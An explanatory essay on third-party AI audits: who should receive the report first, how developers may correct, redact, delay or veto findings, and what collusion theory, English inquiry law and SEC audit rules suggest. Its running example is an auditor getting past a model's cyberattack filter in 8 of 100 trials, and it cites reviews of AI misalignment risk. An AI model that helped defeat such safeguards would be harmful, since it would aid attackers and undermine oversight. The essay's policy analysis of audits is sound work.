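# Who receives a third-party AI audit report first, and how the developer may respond

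## What an AI audit report is and the routes it can take

In a third-party AI audit, an outside organisation examines an AI developer's systems or practices against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and sets out the result in a report. The possible readers of that report are the developer, a regulator if the law gives one a role, and the customers, investors and members of the public who rely on the system. Developers, auditors and lawmakers disagree about who should read it first and what the developer may do to the text before anyone else sees it.

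The order in which people receive an audit report matters because audits produce information, as Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Auditing AI Behavior*, and someone else has to act on it. A regulator who gets the report late, or without its worst finding, is less able to act.

### What an auditor examines, and who pays

An auditor may examine how a model behaves, for example whether it will help with a cyberattack if a user words the request cleverly. The auditor may also examine the developer's practices, such as how the company guards its models against theft and who can stop a release, or check whether the developer complies with a law or with its own published safety policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to do all of this at the companies that build "frontier" systems, meaning those within about a year of the most capable in existence.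 The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of such companies, describes a more modest role in which outsiders may, where appropriate, confirm a developer's own tests and claims and add expertise.

The word "evaluation" can be confusing because Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it, so an audit will normally contain evaluations. For questions of disclosure, it is more useful to define an evaluation narrowly, as an outside examination for which no agreed criteria exist. Most outside work on frontier models is still evaluation in this narrower sense. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing as they define it does not yet exist, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that the field had no standard for a rigorous audit. Cotra (2026),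 in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit so far, since developers do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. Others do not distinguish audits from evaluations. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, uses "third-party AI assessment" for all such work.

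This distinction changes what a developer can dispute. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, concluded in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that anything called an audit needs criteria for both the audit and the auditor. A developer who objects to a finding must then argue that the auditor got the evidence wrong or misapplied the test. Without such criteria, the developer can also argue that the auditor used the wrong test, and no outsider can easily settle that dispute.

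A government inspection differs from both because officials carry it out themselves, under legal powers. The regulator therefore knows the findings before the company does, and no rule is needed about when it gets the report. The question of who sees the report first arises only when a private auditor stands between the regulator and the company, the arrangement Brundage and colleagues favour. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to match the industry's pace, and that using private auditors keeps power over AI oversight from concentrating in one place. Public bodies would set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, fall between government inspectors and private auditors. They are government bodies, but they have tested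 models before release in collaboration with the developers.

The developer usually commissions the audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, examinations typically run under individually negotiated, confidential contracts whose terms regulators rarely see, and the examiners depend on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. A fee that does not depend on the result removes only part of the problem, because the auditor may still want to be hired again the next year. Legal duties are only beginning to appear. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits of AI developers, but Bramwell (2026) complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession meant to carry them out does not yet exist. At the federal level, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board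 oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord does not define independence.

Readers outside the company rely heavily on the report's wording because they cannot check the underlying material. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors if published. The company therefore lets outside evaluators see this information and pass on their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

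### The life of one report

In an invented example, a developer has built a filter meant to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks. An auditor tries 100 times to get past the filter and succeeds 8 times.

The auditor starts with evidence: transcripts of the 100 attempts, the model's settings at the time, server logs and notes from staff interviews. The auditor uses this to write a draft that includes the sentence "The safeguard failed in 8 of 100 trials." A factual-accuracy check may follow, which gives the developer a limited period to point out factual errors in the draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend such checks at fixed points in the process, with controls that keep the company from steering the conclusions. The auditor then completes the final report, which under their plan states the scope of the work, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommended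 repairs.

The report can then split into several versions. The regulator's copy may be complete or may lack some passages, and the public version is normally shorter still. Brundage and colleagues would give the full text to the company's board and senior executives, and "in some cases" to regulators. Other government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The company could write the public summary itself, with the auditor stating that it is fair. An earlier proposal, *Outsider Oversight* (2022), would give the company less discretion by requiring every audit result to go into a report and every report into a register, with a summary open to the public or to vetted applicants.

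### Four routes

There are four main ways to get the report from the auditor to the developer and the regulator.

| Route | While the report is a draft | On the day it is final | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-first | Auditor and developer know the findings | Developer has the report; regulator does not | Developer or auditor passes it to the regulator |
| Simultaneous | Auditor knows the findings; so does the developer, if it checks the draft | Developer and regulator have the same text | Both can question the auditor |
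| Regulator-first | Auditor knows the findings; regulator may already have a warning | Regulator has the report; developer does not | Regulator or auditor informs the developer |
| On-request | Auditor and developer know the findings | Developer has the report; regulator does not | Regulator sees it only if it asks |

The names can mislead because they describe only the final report. Under simultaneous disclosure, the regulator and the developer receive that report at the same time, but if the developer spent the previous month correcting the draft, it has had a month's head start and some influence over the text. To avoid this, a lawmaker can require the auditor to send the draft to both, or to keep the draft and a record of every change for the regulator to consult.

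On-request access has a different weakness, because the regulator has to know that an audit took place and suspect that the report is worth reading. A developer will probably volunteer a favourable report anyway, so the right to ask matters mostly for unfavourable reports, which the regulator is least likely to hear about.

Sending the report to the regulator first makes most sense when the danger is urgent or the auditor suspects the developer of hiding something. The drawback is that officials may act on a mistake that the developer's engineers could have quickly corrected.

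### What the developer may do to the text

People tend to use "review" for everything that happens between draft and publication, which includes at least seven powers a developer might hold. What the regulator reads depends on which of these the developer has. Suppose the developer in the invented case accepts five of the eight failures and disputes three.

The least controversial power is correcting facts. Suppose the server logs show that the auditor's staff accidentally switched the filter off during the three disputed trials. The auditor checks the logs, agrees that the trials are void and removes them from both the failures and the total, so the regulator reads "5 of 97" instead of "8 of 100". The failure rate falls from 8 per cent to a little over 5, making the report more accurate. If instead the filter was on, and the developer complains that the model's answers in those trials were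 too vague to help a real attacker, the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. A right to correct facts does not cover this, and unless the auditor's criteria define failure more narrowly, the regulator should still read "8 of 100". Developers have an obvious motive to present such disagreements as factual corrections.

Commenting is broader but weaker, because the developer may say anything about the draft and the auditor may ignore it. The figure stays at 8, but the auditor may change the wording around it from "failed repeatedly" to "failed in a small minority of trials", and both are true. Whether a regulator can detect such a change depends on what the auditor discloses. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the non-profit evaluator METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported that Anthropic's feedback had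 led to minor changes in wording and method but had not changed their conclusions.

A right of response lets the developer attach its own written reply to the report. Of the seven powers, this one takes the least information away from the reader. A regulator who reads "8 of 100" alongside the developer's argument about the three disputed cases can see that the true figure may be lower and that the developer admits to five. Brundage and colleagues also want the record to show how the auditor dealt with each objection.

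The effect of redaction, the removal of confidential information from a version that others will see, depends on whose copy is redacted. If the developer removes the prompts that defeated a safeguard from the public version only, the regulator can still read them and attackers can't. If it can redact the regulator's copy too, the regulator may learn only that "The safeguard failed in some trials." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in a METR report on Anthropic's research, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to hand over the unredacted text, saying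 it could speed up other developers, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

If the developer can delay the report but not change it, the regulator still reads "8 of 100", but three months later. By then the developer may have repaired the filter, which is the purpose of a remediation period, or it may have released the model without repairing it. Delay does more harm in AI than in most industries because the systems change so quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

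A developer that can veto publication can keep the whole report from the public, though the regulator may still read all of it. If the developer can also veto transmission, it can keep the report from the regulator too. Anthropic could veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact it, and the review was published without redactions. Still, an auditor who knows the developer has a veto may write more cautiously, and a record of publication without vetoes or redactions would not reveal that.

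Last, the developer may be able to appeal to someone other than the auditor, an arbitrator who decides about the three trials. If the appeal suspends delivery, the regulator has to wait, and the developer can in effect delay the report. If it does not, the regulator reads "8 of 100, of which 3 are under appeal" and gets a final figure later. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration, provided it does not significantly delay the audit.

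The report's route and the developer's powers to respond interact. Under developer-first disclosure, a regulator that receives "5 of 97" cannot tell whether the auditor dropped three trials because the filter was off or because it gave in to the developer. A regulator that also has the draft can see that the figure changed and ask why.

### Why the order is contested

The argument for letting the developer read the report first is that mistakes in it can do harm. A regulator who reads "8 of 100" might block a release, and news of the figure might drive away customers or depress the share price before anyone discovers the switched-off filter. The developer knows its system best and can often find such an error fastest. Errors are also likely. The Center for Democracy and Technology observes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that evaluations that reliably measure what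 their makers intend remain notoriously hard to build.

The argument against giving the developer a chance to correct the report is that the developer can also use it to pressure the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an auditor must be free to report concerns "without pressure to soften their conclusions", and must be able to stand by the evidence when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow its scope. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in high standards for assessors, but the concern holds regardless, because an auditor who needs the developer's permission to do the next audit can feel pressure even if nobody applies it.

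Almost everyone on both sides would want the error about the filter corrected. They disagree about whether the regulator should be able to see the draft from before the developer's input. Showing the regulator that draft would expose improper changes, but it might also lead officials to act on errors that were about to be corrected, and lead auditors to put less in their drafts. How much each of these effects matters depends on how often drafts contain real errors, how often a developer's comments change a conclusion, and how much auditors leave out when they know who will read the draft.

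## What economic and legal theory says about the order of disclosure

### The price of an auditor's silence

In 1986 the French economist Jean Tirole published what became the standard model of an inspector who might withhold findings. In the model, a principal wants a job done but cannot see how difficult it is, an agent does the job, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In an AI audit, the principal is the regulator, the agent is the developer and the supervisor is the auditor.

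In Tirole's model, a principal pays an agent more for a hard job than for an easy one, so an agent with an easy job wants the principal to believe that it is hard. A supervisor sometimes finds proof of which kind of job it is, which the supervisor can hide but not forge, and sometimes finds nothing. If the proof shows that the job is hard, the agent wants the principal to see it. If it shows that the job is easy, the agent will pay the supervisor to hide it, up to the amount the agent would lose from disclosure. The principal then can't tell whether the supervisor found nothing or was paid to hide proof, because the report is empty in both cases.

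The supervisor will report honestly only if honesty pays at least as well as silence. In the simplest case, the principal must reward damaging evidence with at least as much as the agent would pay to bury it. For an auditor, it helps to add the risk of getting caught and the fact that disguised favours are worth less than cash. The condition for an honest report is then

R + p · F ≥ k · B

where B is what the developer would lose if the regulator saw the finding, and k is the share of B that the developer could turn into a benefit for the auditor. R is the auditor's reward for reporting, p is the chance that someone later discovers an omission, and F is what the auditor would then lose.

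For an auditor paid by the developer, R is zero at best, because the fee is the same whatever the report says, and negative if a harsh report costs the auditor next year's contract. Suppose that reporting the invented developer's 8 filter failures in 100 trials would delay a release and cost the developer $5 million, and that the developer could turn a fifth of that into something the auditor values, such as a run of future contracts. Silence is then worth $1 million to the auditor. If an omission has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light and would cost the auditor $4 million in lost business, the expected penalty is only $400,000, so the auditor gains by leaving the finding out. The regulator could raise the expected penalty to $1 million by increasing either the chance of discovery to 25 per cent or the penalty to $10 million. But if the developer had $50 million at stake, silence would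 be worth $10 million, and both changes together would raise the expected penalty to only $2.5 million. In this model, the auditor therefore has the strongest incentive to omit the most serious findings.

The regulator can also change the other side of the condition by punishing a failure less severely when the developer repairs it quickly. This reduces B, so the developer gains less by staying silent.

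The model leaves out professional pride, and many auditors would report the finding regardless of their financial incentives. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat later tested how much those incentives matter in practice.

Tirole assumes that nobody can forge evidence, which fits some parts of an audit better than others. A transcript of a model helping with a cyberattack is "hard" information, which a third party can verify. A judgement that the developer has a weak security culture is "soft", and the auditor can overstate or understate it. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor monitors the agent's effort and the evidence is hard. Baliga, in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, showed that the principal benefits from employing a supervisor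 even when nobody can verify the report and all three parties can collude.

A regulator can make evidence more verifiable by asking for the list of planned tests in advance. If the auditor has committed to 100 trials and reports only 97, it must account for the other three, so it can no longer hide a result just by leaving it out.

### What sending the report to both at once changes

Under developer-first disclosure, the developer reads a finished report and can see how each sentence might hurt it. It can then bargain over specific changes, perhaps asking the auditor to soften an adjective or move the worst finding into a separate letter that the regulator never receives. Simultaneous disclosure ends this bargaining because the regulator already has the report when the developer opens it, so the auditor can no longer sell changes to it.

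The developer can still negotiate the scope of the audit before it begins. For instance, if it knows that the filter fails in long conversations, it could negotiate to limit the 100 trials to short ones. The regulator and the developer would then receive the same accurate report, but it would omit the long conversations where the filter fails.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added a deal of this kind to Tirole's model by letting the agent pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. They found that the principal can ignore such deals if monitoring is cheap and likely to find something. This may not apply to frontier AI systems, which are expensive to examine and may yield no findings. To prevent these deals, the principal must increase the difference between the supervisor's pay for a report with evidence and for one without. In an AI audit, that would amount to a bonus for findings, which would tempt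 auditors to pad their reports with trivial or doubtful ones. A regulator that sets the minimum scope of the audit itself avoids this problem, though it needs enough expertise to know what to ask for.

The developer and the auditor can also still bargain over drafts, which leave a record if the auditor keeps them, or in conversations, which often leave none. An auditor who notices during the audit that the filter is failing will probably mention it to an engineer, and usually should, since the engineer may know that someone switched it off. But that conversation also gives the developer a chance to talk the auditor out of the finding before anyone writes it down. Banning such conversations would make audits slower and less accurate. A better safeguard is a dated log of provisional findings that the regulator can inspect later, which raises p, the chance that someone discovers an omission.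 Insiders can also raise p. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing*, a working paper in the same tradition as Tirole's, shows how a principal can use whistle-blowing to keep the supervisor and the agent from colluding.

In theory, a regulator sometimes does best to leave the auditor to deal with the developer alone. Asseyer (2020), in *Collusion and delegation under information control*, studied a principal (here, the regulator) who can also choose what the supervisor (the auditor) learns. That principal does best to leave all dealings with the agent (the developer) to the supervisor if the supervisor has a large budget or if the agent's work is worth little.

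### The price of waiting

The main reason for showing the developer a draft is to catch the auditor's honest mistakes, which the supervisor in Tirole's model never makes. A small calculation can compare that benefit with the drawbacks of delay. Its figures are illustrative, not measured from AI audits.

Suppose that a finding is true with probability q = 0.9. If it is false, the developer's comments expose the error with probability c = 0.6. Acting on a false finding costs w = $10 million, say because the regulator blocks a safe release. Leaving a true finding unaddressed costs h = $50,000 a day. A comment period of D days is worth having only while

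(1 − q) · c · w > q · h · D

The expected saving from corrections is 0.1 × 0.6 × $10 million, or $600,000. The expected cost of delay grows by 0.9 × $50,000, or $45,000, each day, so it equals the saving after about 13 days.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as changing one at a time shows.

| Change to the illustrative figures | Longest wait worth having |
|---|---|
| None | 13 days |
| Findings are true 80% of the time instead of 90% | 30 days |
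| Comments catch 30% of false findings instead of 60% | 7 days |
| A true finding costs $5,000 a day instead of $50,000 | 133 days |
| A true finding costs $500,000 a day | 1 day |

The longest worthwhile period is thirteen days, but the best is probably much shorter. Engineers can check a server log in an afternoon, so most corrections should arrive early. Suppose engineers caught half of all false findings in the first three days and only another tenth in the next ten. The first three days would save $500,000 and cost $135,000. The next ten would save $100,000 and cost $450,000, so the auditor should stop after three.

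The calculation may also overstate the harm from waiting because it assumes that nobody acts on a true finding during the comment period. The developer can start repairs on the first day, and a regulator that needs three weeks to decide loses no time if the comments arrive while it deliberates.

But a developer that sees a finding early can suppress it. If a true finding has a 2 per cent chance of being suppressed, at a cost of $50 million, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $900,000. That exceeds the $600,000 gained from corrections, even before counting losses from delay. With these figures, a comment period can be worthwhile only if the chance of suppression is below about 1.3 per cent.

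The chance that a finding is suppressed is the hardest input to estimate. Comment periods will tend to look better than they are, because corrected errors leave a record and suppressed findings usually do not. Tirole's condition also implies that the chance of suppression depends on how much the developer has at stake. If the most serious findings are the most likely to be suppressed, multiplying the average chance of suppression by the average harm understates the expected harm.

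### Sending both a provisional draft

One possible solution is to send a provisional draft to the developer and the regulator on the same day. The regulator waits for the developer's comments before acting, except in an emergency. The developer can still correct errors, and the regulator will notice if a true finding disappears.

Much of the gain from waiting comes from the emergency exception. Suppose the $50,000 daily cost is an average, with one finding in ten costing $410,000 a day and the others $10,000. Compared with acting at once on everything, waiting ten days on every finding gains $150,000 on average, which is $600,000 from corrections minus $450,000 for delay. If the regulator acts at once on the urgent tenth and waits only on the rest, the average gain rises to about $460,000, because it avoids the large cost of waiting on urgent findings, and waiting ten days on an ordinary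 one costs only $90,000. Swiss and Australian rules for financial firms make a similar exception, in different ways, by having auditors warn the regulator directly about some serious problems.

This arrangement avoids most of the conflict between correcting errors and preventing suppression, but officials who have read an alarming draft will find it hard to wait, since they will get the blame if something goes wrong in the meantime. They may treat too many findings as emergencies and so act on more false ones. A written threshold would help, for instance one that lets the regulator act early only if the danger could cause serious harm before the comment period ends. Even when officials do wait, some may remember the draft's "8 of 100" long after the auditor has corrected it to "5 of 97".

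Sending the first draft to the regulator also means the auditor faces pressure earlier, because a developer that knows this will happen has a strong incentive to argue its case before the draft is written. The dated log of provisional findings is therefore as useful here as under ordinary simultaneous disclosure.

### The right to answer criticism

This section has so far treated a false accusation only as a financial cost. English law also treats it as a possible wrong to the person accused, who should have a chance to answer before the criticism becomes public. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Re Pergamon Press Ltd* (1970). In 1969 the American company Leasco bid for Pergamon Press, whose leading figure was Robert Maxwell, and then withdrew. Pergamon's share price slumped, and the Board of Trade, the government department in charge of company investigations, appointed two inspectors.

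Maxwell promised the inspectors full co-operation. Then Leasco used its shares to remove him from the board and sued him in New York for $22 million. He and his colleagues feared that an interim report would reach Leasco and help its lawsuit, so they refused to answer questions without further guarantees. Between them, they claimed the right to read transcripts of the evidence against them, to cross-examine witnesses and to see any adverse finding before it went into the report.

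Lord Denning, the senior judge, thought that these claims went too far. He also rejected the inspectors' argument that the rules of natural justice did not apply to them because they only investigated and decided nothing. In his view, they had to act fairly because their report could ruin careers and lead to prosecutions. The case digest *in re Pergamon Press Ltd* reports his test that inspectors must give someone a fair opportunity to correct or contradict a charge before criticising them, but that "an outline of the charge will usually suffice". It also quotes Lord Justice Sachs, who described the inspectors' job as finding facts on which others may act. An AI auditor who reports to a regulator has much the same job.

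The inspectors' report went to the government first, even though the case is usually cited in favour of the person facing criticism. The Board of Trade then had to send the company a copy and could decide whether to publish it. The inspectors could also tell the Board about a possible offence before they finished the report. Denning described this procedure without objecting to it. For fairness, he required that the person have a chance to answer the allegations during the investigation, which is possible under any of the four routes.

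Maxwell sued again after the inspectors reported, and lost again. In *Maxwell v Department of Trade* (1974), Denning rejected the idea that inspectors must show people their tentative conclusions. The law firm Allen & Overy's *Maxwellisation* (2016) recounts that the conclusions could be "final and definite" once the person had received a fair hearing.

British practice has gone much further than either judgment. In a process called Maxwellisation, an inquiry sends people the draft passages that criticise them and invites comments before it publishes. A notorious example is the official report on HBOS, a bank that failed in 2008. According to Allen & Overy, 35 people and their lawyers made 1,425 comments, staff analysed each one, and the process took 14 months. Whenever a revision made a criticism harsher, the person concerned got another chance to comment.

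The delay led the House of Commons Treasury Committee to commission a review from the barrister Andrew Green, which appeared in 2016. Green concluded that inquiries should use the practice much more sparingly. An inquiry should put its criticisms to people while it gathers evidence, and show them a draft only if it contains a criticism that they have not yet had a fair chance to answer. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Maxwellisation review and guidelines published* (2016), Green advised that in those cases the chair should set the shortest fair deadline, normally allow one round of comments, consider a word limit and refuse to negotiate the conclusions. People who comment should generally not learn whether their comments changed the text.

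In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Green and his co-author Fraser Campbell described the practice more favourably. Of ten financial reports they examined, only the one on HBOS had been disproportionately delayed. Green suspected that the trouble there began earlier, at interview, because witnesses had seen too few documents to answer the criticisms properly. Ten of the 12 report authors who had used the process found it generally helpful, mostly for correcting errors and testing whether their criticisms were sound. Parallel Parliament's *Maxwellisation Process Debate* (2016) quotes Sir John Chilcot, who led the Iraq war inquiry, telling MPs that the process had improved his report and brought undisclosed documents to light.

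Green and Campbell also saw little sign that lawyers had used the process to water down criticism. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it comes largely from the report writers, who would not readily admit to having given way and might not have noticed. Most of them also did not depend on the people they criticised for their next job, whereas a commercial AI auditor may.

Green thought that 21 days was enough in most cases, and the deadlines in six of the financial reports ran from one to three weeks. With the illustrative figures used above, 21 days would be too long unless delaying a true finding cost less than about $32,000 a day. Delay matters less for a report on a bank that has already failed than for a report on an AI system that people are using.

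Mandatory procedures have proved slower than discretionary ones. The Inquiry Rules 2006 require the chair of a statutory inquiry to send a warning letter to anyone who faces significant criticism. JUSTICE's *When Things Go Wrong* reports that Sir Robert Francis, who investigated failures of care at a hospital trust, estimated that the letters added at least six months to his inquiry. Green recommended revoking the rules. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) says that recent statutory inquiries lasted nearly five years on average, but it does not commit to changing the legislation.

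A right to comment can also keep a report from the government. In 2018 five former managers of the UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, who faced criticism over a contract worth about £6 billion, went to court to stop an inquiry chairman from sending his final report to the minister. The chairman promised to hold it back until the case was over, and at the hearing six months later the minister still did not have it. The judge rejected the claim that the chairman had improperly left his decisions to staff. The inquiry had interviewed people about possible criticisms and then invited comments on the draft, and the judge observed that the second step alone would have been fair.

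An invitation to comment with no deadline is even worse. Maitland Chambers' *R v Secretary of State for Trade & Industry & Ors* describes inspectors who told a man of their provisional criticisms in 1995 and received no written reply for five years. When they delivered their report, he sued them for unfairness.

These are English cases about official investigations and do not bind a private auditor working under contract in California, but their reasoning applies reasonably well to such an audit. It supports telling the developer about each serious criticism before publication, preferably while the audit is still under way. It does not support letting the developer read the finished report before the regulator does, let alone withhold it. A regulator that wants to fine the developer or block a release can hold its own hearing first.

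### Whether developers would tell auditors less

If the law allows the regulator to see everything, developers may tell auditors less. Auditors learn a great deal from what people volunteer. An engineer who would otherwise mention over lunch that the team stopped testing the filter in March may say nothing if the remark could end up in a regulator's file. The developer's lawyers may also advise staff to answer only the question asked and to write less down.

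The candour objection is a good reason to keep reports from the regulator only if developers usually fix the problems they find in private. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system has 100 serious problems. A confidential audit finds 80 of them, while an audit that the regulator can read finds only 50, because staff are more guarded. The regulator makes the developer fix all 50. The confidential audit then does more good only if the developer voluntarily fixes more than 50 of the 80, or about 63 per cent.

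Lawmakers have faced this problem in environmental regulation, where companies often audit themselves. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) analyses why firms do so less than they should. A firm that looks for violations creates evidence that others can use against it. The regulator therefore has to give firms a reason to audit as well as to comply, and a heavy fine for whatever an audit finds can discourage auditing even as it encourages compliance.

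American governments have tried two remedies. Starting with Oregon in 1993, a number of states passed audit-privilege laws, which protect candour by letting a company keep its own environmental audit reports from the authorities and out of legal proceedings. The federal Environmental Protection Agency preferred leniency, and since 1995 it has reduced fines for firms that find a violation themselves, disclose it promptly and correct it.

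In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that firms disclosed under the federal policy with those that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Leniency did get firms to disclose violations, but these were typically minor, and more of them concerned paperwork than pollution. Firms may have kept the serious violations to themselves, or the firms willing to audit themselves may have had fewer of them.

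The comparison with AI audits is imperfect because a firm can decline to audit itself, but a developer can't choose to stay ignorant where the law requires an outside audit. The auditor can also demand logs and run tests, which reveal a broken filter even if no employee mentions it. The candour objection is strongest for information that the auditor can get only from people, such as whether managers ignored a warning.

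Whether a developer co-operates also depends on whom it fears. Maxwell promised full co-operation when he already knew that the inspectors would report to the government, but stopped co-operating once he feared that a report would reach Leasco, which was suing him. If AI developers mainly worry about competitors, litigants and the press, the regulator can read the full report without discouraging co-operation, so long as it keeps the report confidential. The UK government accepted in its 2025 response that inquiry witnesses must be able to speak candidly, and said it would reconsider whether to keep inquiry records exempt from freedom-of-information requests for longer. A regulator of AI companies would need a similar exemption, and good enough computer security to make its promise of confidentiality credible.

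If developers mainly fear the regulator, confidentiality will not help. The auditor can still protect individual staff by reporting that "the team stopped testing in March" without naming the engineer who said so. The regulator can punish developers for withholding information from auditors, and can promise lower fines for problems that a developer voluntarily discloses and fixes. Lower fines also reduce B in Tirole's condition, so the developer gains less from buying the auditor's silence. But they weaken deterrence, because a developer that expects leniency has less reason to prevent the problem.

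## How financial audits divide reports between firm and regulator

A company normally hires and pays the auditor of its accounts, so lawmakers worried long before AI audits existed that auditors might keep quiet about problems. American law has the auditor report problems to the company first, and the regulator is told only if the company fails to act. German law has the auditors of many banks send the whole report directly to the supervisors. European Union law does some of both, depending on what the auditor finds.

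### The American rule: the firm first, then the regulator

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in December 1995, covers audits of companies that file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. stock market regulator. An auditor has to raise a problem inside the company, usually more than once, before the SEC hears about it (*15 USC 78j1*).

Suppose an auditor finds signs that a company has recorded sales to a customer that does not exist. The auditor first determines whether someone has probably broken the law and how that could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor must then tell management "as soon as practicable" and make sure that the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, also knows.

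The company now has a chance to correct the problem. The auditor has to report to the full board only after reaching three conclusions. The first is that the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts. The second is that senior management has not taken "timely and appropriate" action and the board has not made it do so. The third is that the auditor expects this failure to justify either resigning or departing from its standard report on the accounts.

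If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday. The auditor may also resign at that point, but it must still send the report by the same deadline.

The weak point comes earlier, because the law sets no deadline for the company's repairs and leaves the auditor to decide when they are no longer timely. An auditor who wants to keep the client can keep waiting for management to act. Each of the three conclusions is also a judgement, which makes it "soft" information in the sense used in the collusion models. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have three chances to argue its auditor out of going further.

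If the company corrects its sales figures in time, the SEC receives no report under section 10A. A company that can avoid a report by fixing the problem has less reason to buy the auditor's silence. But the regulator then can't check whether the fix worked or see patterns across companies. Missing those patterns could be serious in AI, because if five developers quietly fix the same flaw in their filters, other developers get no warning about it.

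The company also has some control over what the SEC reads. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) describes the company's notice as a short document that identifies the company and the auditor, gives the date of the auditor's report and summarises it, so the company can describe the finding in its own words. The auditor will see the notice and may object, but section 10A gives an auditor no specific duty to correct a misleading summary. If the company sends no notice, the SEC gets the auditor's own text. A lawmaker who copied this rule for AI could easily address the risk of misleading summaries by requiring the company to attach the auditor's report.

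Congress barred private lawsuits against auditors over what they write in reports that section 10A requires them to send to the SEC. An auditor who wilfully fails to send such a report faces a civil penalty, and so does anyone else who caused the failure, which could include a manager who talked the auditor out of reporting.

"Firm first" is also more specific in financial auditing than it usually is in AI, because a listed company's auditor answers to the audit committee. The committee hires the auditor, sets its pay and settles disagreements between the auditor and management. Its members must be independent directors, who may not take consulting fees from the company. The auditor must also give the committee its important written exchanges with management, including any list of errors that management has not corrected. In an AI audit, "the developer" could mean an independent director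 or the engineer who built a faulty filter, and the director has much less reason to bury the finding.

### How often auditors report

Auditors rarely escalate a matter to the SEC. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, counted six reports to the SEC by mid-December 1999, almost four years after the rule took effect (*Securities Exchange Act*, 2000). It counted 23 more by mid-May 2003, for a total of 29 (*Securities Exchange Act*, 2003).

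The SEC's 2025 statement gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in all. Subtracting the first 29 reports leaves a little over five a year since 2003, slightly fewer than in the three and a half years before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased the role of audit committees and the penalties for failing to report fraud, but it did not lead to a lasting rise in reports. The SEC kept the reporting duty unchanged but let the rule's paperwork approval expire in 2021, because American law does not require approval for a form that fewer than ten people a year submit. The SEC asked for the approval back in its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025), in case reports ever reached ten a year.

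The SEC told the GAO that it had handled about 600 enforcement cases in its most recent fiscal year, of which about 23 per cent (nearly 140) involved accounting or auditing. Auditors had sent in 29 reports in more than seven years. The gap shows that the SEC learns about most accounting problems in other ways. It does not measure how often auditors kept quiet, because many of the 140 cases may have involved frauds that the auditor never noticed or that the company dealt with.

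John Dingell, the congressman who had asked for the count, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats (2003). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main body, told the GAO that companies usually take prompt action once an auditor raises an illegal act, often with the help of lawyers, so the auditor has nothing left to report. The institute had not studied the question, but the SEC gave the explanation some support when it stated that the duty to report gives auditors more leverage to make management correct illegal acts.

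If that is right, the rule works mainly as a threat, and a low count is a good sign. But the count would be just as low if auditors were avoiding the three conclusions that would force them to report. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to know how often auditors report illegal acts to audit committees and how many of those cases lead to a real fix, and section 10A does not require anyone to give the SEC that information.

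Enforcement cases suggest that at least some auditors kept quiet. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report likely illegal acts, the first in October 2000. Six had settled. In five, the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC, and in the sixth they paid penalties. Seven alleged failures is a lot compared with 29 reports, especially since the SEC could act only on the failures it discovered.

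Less is known about later reports. Francine (2012), a blogger who covers the audit industry, filed a freedom-of-information request with the SEC for the number of reports since January 2007 and copies of them. The SEC refused because the law protects these reports as it does the SEC's investigation files. But it searched for actions against auditors who had failed to report illegal acts between January 2007 and September 2011, a period that includes the financial crisis, and found no record of any. In Tirole's terms, an auditor in those years had little reason to think that silence would be punished.

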